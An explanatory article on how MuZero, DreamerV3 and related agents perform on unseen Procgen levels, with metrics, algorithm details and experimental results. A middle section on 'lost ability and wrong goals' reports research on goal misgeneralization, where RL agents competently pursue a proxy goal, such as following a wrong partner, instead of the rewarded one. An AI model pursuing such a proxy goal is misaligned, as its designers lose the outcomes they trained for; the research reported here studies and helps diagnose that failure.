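# How MuZero, Dreamer and other model-based agents perform on levels they were not trained on

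## Held-out levels, learned models and two ways to fail

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, such as a game screen, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase total reward. A model-free agent learns the policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, directly from experience. A model-based agent also learns a world model, a network that takes the current situation and a possible action and predicts the reward and what will happen next, often in compressed form. The agent can use these predictions to choose its next action, or train on them as if they were real experience. MuZero, from DeepMind, and the Dreamer series, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, are among the best-known model-based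 agents.

A learned model should help an agent in unfamiliar environments. An agent whose model captures how walls, keys and enemies behave could plan a route through a maze it has never seen, where stored reactions to old mazes might be useless. Standard tests of this idea came late. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the most popular benchmarks for model-based agents tested them in their training environments, and that studies of generalization mostly used their own tasks, which made the results hard to compare. Experiments on new levels need to establish whether a model-based agent copes better than a model-free one and, where it fails, whether it has lost the ability to play or is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

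### Levels from a generator

For years, researchers usually tested agents on a collection of Atari games, where an agent meets nearly the same screens again and again. A high score there may reflect skill or a memorized sequence of moves. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 small games built to distinguish the two. A program generates each level, meaning one concrete layout, at random, and a number called the seed determines the result. In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the far right, the program varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles. In Maze, it varies the maze's layout and its size, from 3×3 to 25×25 cells.

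The standard procedure is to train the agent only on levels from a fixed set of seeds, then stop all learning and test it on levels from the generator's full range. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels at the hard difficulty setting and 200 at the easy one. A held-out level is one from the same generator that the agent never encountered in training.

Another experiment in the same paper shows why test levels need to be separate from training levels. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode, roughly as in Atari games. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the levels were put in random order, it turned out that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Training on randomly chosen levels works better but requires many levels. Agents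 trained with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm, overfitted strongly to small training sets and needed as many as 10,000 levels before their test scores matched their training scores.

The tests described so far use new levels from the training generator. A shifted test uses levels that the generator would not produce. In CoinRun, for example, a held-out level has new platforms and obstacles, but the generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end. If an experimenter moves the coin to the middle, or adds more hazards than the generator would, the test is shifted. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the distinction precise by treating the seed, or whatever else determines the level, as a "context" that stays fixed during an episode. The training and test contexts come from the same probability distribution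 in a held-out test and from different distributions in a shifted test. A robot trained in simulation and then used in a real room faces this kind of shift.

A held-out test measures how well the agent has learned the regularities of the generator. A shifted test deliberately breaks one of those regularities, which makes its scores harder to interpret. Levels with denser hazards may be more difficult, in which case even a perfect player would score lower on them, and part of the drop is unrelated to generalization. Anand and colleagues also distinguish a third kind of test, which they call task generalization, in which the world stays the same but the reward function changes, for example to reward pushing an object instead of picking it up.

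### What the scores measure

Raw scores differ wildly between games, so Procgen results usually appear as normalized scores:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

The minimum and maximum are fixed constants for each game. To find the minimum, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with the screen masked out and recorded its score. For most games, the maximum follows from the rules. In CoinRun the constants are 5 and 10, and a coin is worth 10 points. A policy that cannot see therefore collects the coin in roughly half of the levels, and an agent that collects it in eight levels out of ten has a raw score of 8 but a normalized score of 0.6. A normalized score of zero means the agent did no better than the masked policy, and a negative score means it did worse.

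Two further measures compare training with testing. The generalization gap is the training score minus the score on held-out levels. The share retained is the held-out score divided by the training score. Three invented agents show how these can disagree:

| Agent | Training score | Held-out score | Generalization gap | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 90% |
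| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

Agent A scores highest on new levels but also has the largest gap between training and test scores. Whether A "generalizes better" than B therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the score on new levels, which is higher for A, or to the drop from training, which is smaller for B. Kirk and colleagues discuss a similar pair and see a case for the agent with the smaller gap, because someone about to use it in a new setting can be more confident that it will perform about as it did in training. They still generally recommend putting the test score first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to break ties.

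That seems right, because an agent can have a small gap without playing well. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero. Cobbe and colleagues found games where the gap was small only because the agent did poorly on both training and test levels. Agent C does nearly that poorly, yet it beats A if we compare only their gaps. The most informative comparison is between agents with similar training scores, because a difference on held-out levels then can't come from one of them having learned the game better during training.

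The share retained has its own weakness, because it depends on which score counts as zero. If an agent's raw CoinRun score falls from 9 in training to 7 on held-out levels, it has kept 78 percent of its raw points, but its normalized score has fallen by half, from 0.8 to 0.4. The ratio is meaningless when the training score is near the blind baseline. For comparison, MuZero averaged 0.72 on its Procgen training levels and 0.50 on new ones in experiments by Anand and colleagues.

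### MuZero searches before it acts

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program for board games. AlphaZero looked ahead with a perfect simulator, since its makers had supplied the rules. MuZero gets no rules and learns a substitute from play. Each decision goes like this:

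1. A representation network encodes the recent observations as a hidden state, $s^0$, which is a block of numbers. In Atari the input is the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions.
2. A dynamics network unrolls the model. Given a hidden state and a candidate action, it returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$. It never produces a picture.
3. A prediction network reads two things off each hidden state: $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$. The policy $p$ is a set of probabilities for which action to take; the value $v$ is an estimate of all the discounted reward still to come. In discounting, each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1.
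4. A tree search uses these networks to compare possible futures, and the agent picks an action according to the result.

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of imagined action sequences a branch at a time. Each simulation starts at $s^0$ and moves down the tree, choosing at every node the action with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + 1.25 \cdot P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

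(The factor 1.25 is the published constant; a logarithmic term that goes with it is negligible for short searches.) Here $Q$ is the average return that earlier simulations found through that action, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ counts visits. An action that looks promising to the policy network and has had few visits gets a try. As visits pile up, the returns found so far take over. When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, $l$ steps down, the model adds one new node, and the search credits every action on the path with the return that followed it. Seen from the root this is

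$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

The first terms are the predicted rewards along the path, and the last is the value network's estimate of the rewards after it. MuZero runs 50 such simulations per search in Atari and 800 in board games, then samples its move in proportion to each root action's visit count.

Training reuses the search results. MuZero stores its games, takes out a stretch of one, feeds the actions it really took through the model for five steps, and compares predictions with what happened. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is a sum over those steps:

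$$l_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\,l^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p_t^k)+l^{v}(z_{t+k},v_t^k)+l^{r}(u_{t+k},r_t^k)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The policy term pulls the predicted policy $p$ towards $\pi$, the action probabilities from the search. The value term pulls $v$ towards $z$, which in Atari is the sum of the real rewards over the next several steps and the search's estimate of the rewards after that. The reward term pulls $r$ towards the observed reward $u$. The last term only keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Since search usually finds better moves than the raw policy, the policy improves by copying the search, and the next search starts from a better policy.

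No term in the loss requires the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. A model like this, which only has to predict rewards, values and policies accurately, is called value-equivalent. The network doesn't have to use capacity on scenery, but training can discard a detail that didn't affect reward on 500 training levels and does affect it on a new one.

Search at the moment of acting can also add little to a trained agent's play. Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the number of simulations given to a fully trained MuZero. In Go, play kept improving with searches far longer than those used in training. In Atari, the gains were slight and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the agent played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Training had apparently built most of the benefit of search into the Atari policy.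 MuZero had trained on these games, so the result leaves open whether search matters more in situations the policy handles less well.

### Dreamer practises in imagination

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer. DreamerV3 trains three parts concurrently: a world model, a critic that estimates total future reward from a state, and an actor that chooses actions.

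The world model is recurrent: at each step it computes a memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous state code and the last action. An encoder combines $h_t$ with the current screen image to produce a compact state code $z_t$, while a dynamics predictor predicts $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, a decoder reconstructs the image, a reward predictor estimates the immediate reward, and a third output estimates whether the episode continues. The training loss penalizes errors in these three outputs and any mismatch between the predicted code and the encoder's code. A smaller term in the loss pushes the encoder towards codes that are easy to predict.

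Image reconstruction is the main difference from MuZero's model. This self-supervised loss adds a training signal that needs no reward, so the model learns from every frame, including during long stretches of a game without points. The model also has to keep track of things that have never earned a point.

Once the dynamics predictor can guess the next code without a screen, the model can run on its own output. Training in imagination starts from a state in the agent's stored experience. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode goes on, the actor picks again, and so on over a horizon of 16 steps. The critic supplies an estimate of what lies beyond the end. For each imagined step Dreamer computes a return

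$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ the continuation flag, $v_t$ the critic's estimate, $\gamma$ a discount factor of 0.997, and $\lambda$ a setting that balances the critic's estimate against the longer imagined future. The critic learns to predict these returns, and it also trains, with a lower weight, on stored real trajectories. The actor learns to favour actions whose return exceeded the critic's estimate, with a small bonus for staying varied.

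In the real game, DreamerV3 samples each action from its actor, in the paper's words "without lookahead planning". The world model still runs, because its encoder and memory produce the state that the actor reads, but the agent does not compare possible futures. Of the two agents, only MuZero does decision-time planning, which means searching through predicted futures before choosing an action. In an unfamiliar maze, DreamerV3 has to rely on what its actor learned while imagining other mazes. MuZero can first try out a few routes in its model, although the model may be inaccurate there.

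A Dreamer-style model does not require this choice. PlaNet, an earlier agent from Hafner's group, had similar learned components and planned with them at every step. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how PlaNet generates many candidate action sequences, predicts the trajectory each would lead to, and adds up the predicted reward.

Anand and colleagues list three ways a model might help an agent generalize. Learning the model can improve the agent's internal representations, the agent can use the model to choose actions, and the model can supply training data or better training targets. MuZero uses all three, while DreamerV3 uses only the first and third. Anand and colleagues use "planning" to mean both acting with the model and training with it, so a gain they attribute to planning does not necessarily come from search during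 the test.

### Lost ability and wrong goals

An agent of either kind may score badly on a level it has not seen because of a capability failure, in which it no longer acts competently towards any goal. It might get stuck, die at once or wander. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example from a 3D world in which an agent earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres correctly, and the agent learns to do the same by following it. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

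In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent stays competent in the new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Shah and colleagues produced this in the same agent by replacing the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed the bot from one wrong sphere to the next, even as its reward, which it could observe, fell further below zero. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the network represents the goal internally or has anything like a desire.

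In that example, the agent ended up pursuing a proxy goal, following the partner, which coincided with the rewarded goal throughout training but not later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name two preconditions for this failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over to the test, and some proxy must track the reward in training but not in the test. Neither guarantees the failure. They expect an agent to settle on the proxy when it is easier to learn than the real goal, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

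Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was throughout the sphere example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* distinguishes it from goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what the designers wanted.

The two groups define goal misgeneralization slightly differently. Langosco and colleagues require low test reward and behaviour that is more probable under a policy optimizing some reward than under an unoptimized one. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little further tuning would get it to do the task. Under this stricter definition, an agent that competently collects the wrong object but could not have reached the right one has a capability problem. The stricter definition is more useful for deciding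 what to fix, but it is harder to check because it requires extra training that few experiments include.

Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with learned models of reward and of how the world changes. A better world model should make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more effectively towards the wrong outcome. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it means that improving the world model is not a safe response to every low test score.

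The score alone does not distinguish the two failures. In CoinRun, an agent scores zero if it falls into the first chasm, and also if it clears every obstacle but stops at the end wall without touching the coin, which has been moved. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the agent did, so Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stalls separately from runs that reached the end without the coin.

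A milder case from Shah and colleagues shows how easily the mistake could happen. In a small grid world, agents earn reward for apples and lose it when monsters catch them; shields protect them but earn nothing. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, kept gathering shields in 200-step episodes after most of the monsters were gone. It collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Judged only by its apple count, it would have seemed a somewhat weaker player, but the number of shields it gathered showed that it was capable and had partly wrong priorities. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix the problem.

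Held-out levels are a poor test for wrong goals. Every ordinary CoinRun level has its coin at the right-hand end, so an agent that heads right and ignores coins can have the same score on new levels, and the same generalization gap, as one that heads for the coin. Held-out levels can expose a wrong goal when the training set is very small, because a coincidence that holds across ten levels may not hold across the generator's whole range. Otherwise, a proxy goal can be detected only when someone changes the levels to separate it from the reward.

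## MuZero on Procgen: training on 500 levels, testing on new ones

Held-out levels rarely show that an agent has learned the wrong goal, but they can show whether an agent with a learned model keeps more of its skill on new layouts than an agent without one. Anand and colleagues tested this in an unusually well controlled experiment. They trained MuZero separately on each of Procgen's 16 games at the hard difficulty setting, using 500 levels per game, and tested it on levels from the generator's full range. Training lasted 30 million frames per game, compared with the 200 million that Cobbe and colleagues use by default for PPO. The network and its settings came from earlier work on Atari, and they did not tune them for any Procgen game.

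MuZero Reanalyse, the version of the agent used here, stores its old games and repeats the search on them with the current network, so the training targets from those games improve as the network does. It receives the last 15 frames as input and, as in Atari, runs 50 simulations per search.

### A control with the same network

If MuZero beats PPO, the reason could be its model, its search, its larger network or its reuse of old experience. To narrow this down, Anand and colleagues built a second agent from MuZero's own code, with the same network architecture and the same replay of stored games but no tree search. This control uses Q-learning, which estimates for each action the total discounted reward that will follow it. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random move. Its training target is

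$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\gamma^3 r_{t+3}+\gamma^4 r_{t+4}+\gamma^5\max_a Q(s_{t+5},a)$$

The first five terms are rewards the agent received. The last term is an estimate of all later rewards, made by a slightly older copy of the network.

This control is only loosely "model-free". To stay close to MuZero's architecture, the team split the estimate into two parts, $Q(s,a)=\hat r+\gamma V(s')$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $s'$ is the hidden state that a dynamics network predicts for the next step. The control therefore still learns one step of dynamics and compares actions by their predicted results, but it has no search and no model trained over longer sequences. The team did not test an agent without a dynamics network, so the comparison may understate what a model contributes.

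Two other agents are intermediate between the control and MuZero. One trains the dynamics network over five steps, as MuZero does, but still learns and acts by Q-learning. The other does the same and also learns to reconstruct the screen. Three variants of MuZero with extra training losses bring the total to seven agents. The gaps and shares below are calculated from the rounded average scores.

| Agent | Training score | Held-out score | Generalization gap | Share retained |
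|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 71% |
| Q-learning + five-step model | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Q-learning + five-step model + reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 82% |
| MuZero | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 69% |
| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 76% |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 81% |
| MuZero + self-predictive loss | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 81% |

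### Better play, but no smaller a drop

MuZero scores 0.50 on new levels, compared with 0.36 for Q-learning. It leads by about the same proportion on the training levels, so its advantage on new levels comes mainly from playing Procgen better overall, not from keeping more of its training score.

In an intermediate agent without search, training the model over five steps raised the held-out score from 0.36 to 0.45. Moving from that agent to full MuZero added another 0.05 on new levels but 0.12 on training levels, which widened the gap between the two. Adding reconstruction to the Q-learning agent instead raised the held-out score to 0.54, above plain MuZero's 0.50.

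The scores are medians over three runs with different random seeds, or five runs for plain MuZero and for MuZero with reconstruction. On new levels, plain Q-learning scored from 0.35 to 0.37, Q-learning with the five-step model from 0.44 to 0.47, and MuZero from 0.48 to 0.55. These ranges don't overlap, so the order of the three agents is fairly secure for so few runs. Q-learning with reconstruction scored from 0.45 to 0.54, which overlaps heavily with MuZero's range, so it is safer to conclude that it matched MuZero than that it did better. Matching MuZero is still notable because this agent does no planning.

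The scores may also overstate how well Q-learning generalizes. The basic control scored higher on new levels than on its training levels in five of the 16 games, and the version with a five-step model did so in seven. In FruitBot, for example, the version with the model scored 0.61 in training and 0.72 on new levels. MuZero scored higher on new levels in one game, by 0.01. New levels from the same generator shouldn't be systematically easier. Perhaps the Q-learning agents' training scores include their deliberate random moves and their test scores do not, although Anand and colleagues do not discuss this. If so, Q-learning's training score without those moves is higher than 0.51, and it retains less than 71 percent of that score on new levels.

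Compared with Q-learning plus a five-step model, MuZero scored higher on new levels in 13 games (by 0.02 or less in three of them), tied in Heist and fell far behind in Chaser and FruitBot. Without those last two games, MuZero averaged 0.78 on training levels and 0.53 on new ones, while the other agent averaged 0.59 and 0.39. Each agent kept roughly two-thirds of its training score, so in most games planning made the agent much stronger without changing how much of its skill carried over to new levels.

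"Planning" here covers both choosing moves by search and training the policy on the search's results, so the extra points could come from either. Anand and colleagues did not test the agent on held-out levels with search turned off, which would have separated the two effects. They note that very shallow planning, even a single step, may be enough in these games. The experiment supports MuZero's method as a whole, but it is only weak evidence that looking ahead helps in an unfamiliar level.

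### Training the model to predict more than reward

Plain MuZero's model is value-equivalent. The three extra losses, all self-supervised, give it something to predict besides rewards, values and policies.

Reconstruction trains a decoder to redraw the screen from the hidden state. The usual loss averages the squared error over all pixels, which lets the decoder get a good result from the background and neglect an enemy a few pixels wide. To prevent this, the team added the single worst error in the image:

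$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}(x_p-\hat x_p)^2+\max_p\,(x_p-\hat x_p)^2$$

where $x_p$ is the true colour value at position $p$, $\hat x_p$ is the decoder's value, and $N$ is the number of values in the image.

The contrastive loss never draws a picture. The model starts from a real frame, applies the actions that the agent really took, and produces a vector $x_n$ for each future step $n$. An encoder turns the actual frame at that step into a vector $y_n$. Training then poses a multiple-choice problem, which is to pick out $y_n$ from a set of vectors that belong to other frames. Leaving out a regularization term, the loss has the form

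$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(x_n,y_n)/0.1)}{\sum_j\exp(\cos(x_n,y_j)/0.1)}$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and the sum runs over the right answer and the decoys. The loss is small when the prediction resembles the true frame's vector and no other.

The self-predictive loss scales the predicted and true vectors to the same length, then penalizes the squared distance between them, without using decoys.

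With 500 training levels, all three losses raised MuZero's median held-out score: reconstruction to 0.57, the contrastive loss to 0.63 and the self-predictive loss to 0.64. Every run with the contrastive or self-predictive loss scored above the best plain run. The reconstruction runs varied far more, from 0.54 to 0.75, and included the best single run of any agent, which is a reason not to rank the three losses too confidently. MuZero also learned faster with the contrastive loss, reaching plain MuZero's final held-out score after 10 million frames, a third of the data.

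Unlike planning, these losses raised the share of the training score that agents kept on new levels. When Anand and colleagues compared agents with equal training scores, those with an extra loss generally did better on new levels. The effect was largest in Jumper, a platform game in which a rabbit has to find a carrot, with an on-screen compass showing the carrot's direction and distance. Plain MuZero scored 0.75 in training and 0.32 on new levels. With reconstruction it scored 0.87 and 0.77, and the other two losses had almost the same effect. Adding the reconstruction loss to Q-learning with the five-step model improved its score on new levels even more, from 0.09 to 0.66.

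To see what the model gains, Anand and colleagues trained separate decoders to produce pictures from MuZero's hidden states in two games, without altering those states. In Chaser, a maze game modelled on Ms. Pac-Man, plain MuZero's hidden state contained the character's exact position at the current step but lost it by five steps into the predicted future. The model trained with reconstruction retained it. A value-equivalent model is free to discard scenery, but the player's position matters to the task, so the researchers conclude that reward alone may be too weak a signal to teach even the relevant part of a varied game. However, the evidence is a handful of images, and the scores support the conclusion in only one of the two games. In Climber, reconstruction raised the held-out score from 0.42 to 0.76. In Chaser, retaining the character's position was evidently not enough to play well,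 as the score stayed at 0.24 with reconstruction, while the contrastive and self-predictive losses each raised it to 0.89.

The extra losses don't help in every game. In Dodgeball, MuZero's score on new levels fell from 0.77 to 0.29 with the contrastive loss and to 0.41 with the self-predictive one. Its training scores fell just as far, so the losses interfered with learning the game itself.

The benefit of self-supervision disappeared when the reward changed instead of the layout. Anand and colleagues tested this on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, using tasks whose reward functions the agents had not seen in training. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6 percent of attempts at those tasks and 26.5 percent of attempts at new ones, with no further training. Q-learning succeeded in 85.2 and 6.8 percent. Adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero made little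 difference (25.0 percent on new tasks), and the other two self-supervised losses reduced success to between 17 and 18 percent. With 45 training tasks the differences were smaller: MuZero succeeded in 17.7 percent of attempts at new tasks, Q-learning in 10.8 percent, and MuZero with the best extra loss in 18.5 percent. The team suspects that a model trained on one set of tasks over-represents what mattered in them, and that an agent facing an unknown reward first has to find out what the reward is, even if it has a good model of the arm. Planning helped more than self-supervision in these tests, whereas self-supervision did more to raise the share of performance that agents retained on new Procgen levels.

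### From ten levels to an unlimited supply

The number of training levels mattered more than any of these design choices. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero and its three variants on 10, 100, 500 and unlimited levels. The table shows each agent's scores on levels from the full range.

| Agent | 10 levels | 100 levels | 500 levels | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
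| MuZero + reconstruction | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| MuZero + contrastive loss | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| MuZero + self-predictive loss | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The four plain MuZero agents in the top row had similar training scores, from 0.73 with 10 levels to 0.71 with an unlimited supply. On new levels, the agent trained on 10 levels kept a tenth of its training score, and the one trained on 100 kept 40 percent. The 10-level agent did little better on new levels than a policy that cannot see the screen, even though it had a learned model and could search with it before every move.

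The extra self-supervised losses barely helped when MuZero trained on 10 levels. They helped much more with 100 levels, where MuZero with reconstruction scored almost as high as plain MuZero trained on 500. This suggests that self-supervision cannot make up for a lack of variety in the training levels, but helps the agent learn more from a moderate amount of it. A researcher who tested these losses on a single fixed environment could easily miss their benefit.

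With unlimited levels, the training and test levels no longer differ, so the 0.68 and 0.93 in the last column measure how well the agents learned the games. Reconstruction scores highest here, after being the weakest of the three at 500 levels. Most cells in the table, including all those for 10 and 100 levels, come from a single run, so the table is reliable for the broad trend but not for finer comparisons.

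Cobbe and colleagues found something similar with PPO. They also found that in many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels improved the training score too. They suggest that a large set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for hard ones. The MuZero variants share this trend, but plain MuZero does not. With reconstruction, MuZero's training score rose from 0.76 on 10 levels to 0.93 on the full range.

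The team ran the Q-learning control only with 500 levels, so the results do not show whether a model-based agent needs fewer training levels than a model-free one to reach the same score.

### Chaser and FruitBot: games MuZero did not learn

In FruitBot, a robot moves through gaps in walls, collecting fruit and avoiding other objects, which take away more points than fruit adds. MuZero scored 0.31 on new levels and Q-learning scored 0.69. Anand and colleagues attribute results like this to an inaccurate model. If each predicted step is slightly wrong, the errors accumulate along an imagined sequence, and the search rates a bad move highly. Q-learning avoids this problem because it looks only one step ahead.

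FruitBot fits this explanation fairly well, since reconstruction raised MuZero's score to 0.57. Chaser fits it badly, because the basic Q-learning control did even worse than MuZero (0.17) and reconstruction, which should have helped, didn't improve MuZero's score. But training Q-learning's model over five steps raised its score to 0.68, which shows that learning a model over several steps can help a lot in a game where planning with one apparently did not.

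MuZero scored poorly on new levels of FruitBot and Chaser because it had not learned the games in 30 million frames, not because the levels were new. It scored 0.33 in training and 0.31 on new levels in FruitBot, and 0.28 and 0.24 in Chaser, so it carried over nearly all of its limited skill. In Plunder, by contrast, its score fell by more than half, from 0.38 to 0.17. Anyone who looked only at held-out scores would count all three games as MuZero's worst generalization failures outside the mazes.

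On CoinRun, MuZero's normalized score was 0.98 on the training levels and 0.64 on new ones. This means it collected the coin in 99 percent of training levels and 82 percent of new ones. We can't tell from this drop which goal the agent was pursuing.

### Maze and Heist: worse than playing blind

In Maze, the player is a mouse looking for a piece of cheese. MuZero's normalized score fell from 0.58 in training to −0.25 on new mazes. The cheese is worth 10 points, so these scores mean that MuZero found it in about 75 percent of the training mazes and 25 percent of the new ones. A policy trained without seeing the screen finds it in about 40 percent, presumably because the generator produces many small mazes that an agent can solve by wandering. All seven agents in the experiment did worse than this policy on new mazes. Q-learning scored −0.41, which corresponds to a success rate of 15 percent.

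The results in Heist are similar. The player has to collect coloured keys, open the matching locks and reach a gem in a maze. MuZero reached the gem in about 6 percent of new levels, against 20 percent for the blind policy. Only Q-learning with the five-step model and reconstruction did better than the blind policy, by a small margin.

A score below the blind baseline means that being able to see made the agent do worse. A failure to generalize should only leave it with no useful skill, and so with a score near the baseline. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, offer an explanation that applies to agents with and without a model. They imagine a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time. It can learn to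 read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so following the map is the best strategy there and training gives it no reason to peek. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it misreads more than 5 percent of them, it would do better to ignore the map and peek.

The underlying point is about missing information. A limited set of training levels is compatible with many different ideas of how unseen levels work. In a new maze, the screen may show every wall, but an agent that can't reliably read the screen is in the same position as one that can't see part of the maze. The standard formalism for acting with hidden information is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call the problem that an agent faces on new levels an epistemic POMDP, because the information is hidden by the agent's limited knowledge and not by the game. If $D$ stands for everything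 the agent experienced in training, the expected score of a policy $\pi$ on new levels is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

which is its average score $J_M$ over all the worlds $M$ that remain possible, weighted by their probability given $D$. Ordinary training maximizes something else, the score in the training levels themselves.

The difference can be large. Suppose a maze has a fork where, judging from training, the left branch has a 64 percent chance of being right, and the wrong branch leads back to the fork. An agent trained in the ordinary way tends to go left every time, so in 36 percent of such mazes it goes in circles until time runs out. An agent with a memory should try the other branch after one failure. For an agent without one, Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy is to choose at random, giving each branch a probability proportional to the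 square root of its chance of being right. Here the ratio is 0.8 to 0.6, so the agent should go left 57 percent of the time. It would not learn this from the training mazes, because in a maze it knows, one branch is always correct.

They also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible world and still do worse on average than acting at random. For example, an action might earn 1 point in nine worlds out of ten and lose 19 in the tenth. Always choosing it is the best policy in nine of the worlds but averages −1 point per step, while choosing randomly between it and an action that scores 0 averages −0.5.

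Their experiments reproduce the effect in a simple task, where an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right, losing a point for each mistake. A standard Q-learning agent kept repeating the same wrong answer. Variants that guessed at random after a first mistake, or tried the remaining options in order of probability, matched its training score and did better on new pictures. In Procgen's Maze, with only 50 training levels, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the random policy it had started from.

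Much of this fits the MuZero results. The collapse affected both agents that plan and agents that don't, as we would expect if planning isn't the cause. It happened in games where one wrong route loses the entire reward. In StarPilot, a shooting game where a mistake or two loses only part of the score, MuZero kept 82 percent of its training score. The same account would also explain the blind policy's advantage. A policy that can't tell mazes apart can't learn a separate route for each one, so training pushes it towards movements that work in many mazes.

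Heist fits the account of misapplied skill less well, because MuZero's training score there was only 0.13, so it had little skill to misapply. The larger problem is that Anand and colleagues report scores but not what the agents did in the mazes they failed. MuZero may have kept entering the same dead end, as the account predicts, or wandered without a plan. Its 15 frames of history would often have been enough to show that it was stuck, but its training on familiar mazes would not have taught it to respond.

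### Exploring when the networks disagree

If overconfident route-following is the problem, an agent that explores when it is uncertain should do much better. Ghosh and colleagues tested a simple agent of this kind, LEEP, which trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and combines them so that it acts more randomly where the four disagree. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball.

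Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) extended this idea in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*. They first tested how far an agent can get purely by recognizing mazes it has trained on. They gave the agent a memory and trained it on 128 mazes with invisible walls and an invisible goal. It learned to solve 85 percent of them, which it could do only by working out from its bumps and movements which maze it was in. On new mazes it did about as well as a random policy.

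They then trained a policy to explore and ignored the game's own reward. At each step it earned

$$r_I(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k\text{-NN}}\rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the current screen, shrunk to a low resolution, and $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th most similar screen from earlier in the same episode. The reward is high when the agent reaches somewhere unlike the places it has just been. This exploring policy lost only 1.7 percent of its score when it moved from 200 training mazes to new ones. A policy trained to find the cheese lost 38.8 percent. Their explanation is that a fixed reward ties each training maze to one route that the network can memorize, and exploration does not.

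The full agent, ExpGen, combines the exploring policy with ten PPO networks trained on the real reward. If enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps, in the hope of reaching a place where the networks agree again. These are the success rates on new levels, after training on 200 levels at the easy setting:

| Agent | Maze | Heist |
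|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56% | 24% |
| LEEP | 66% | 45% |
| ExpGen with PPO | 83% | 74% |

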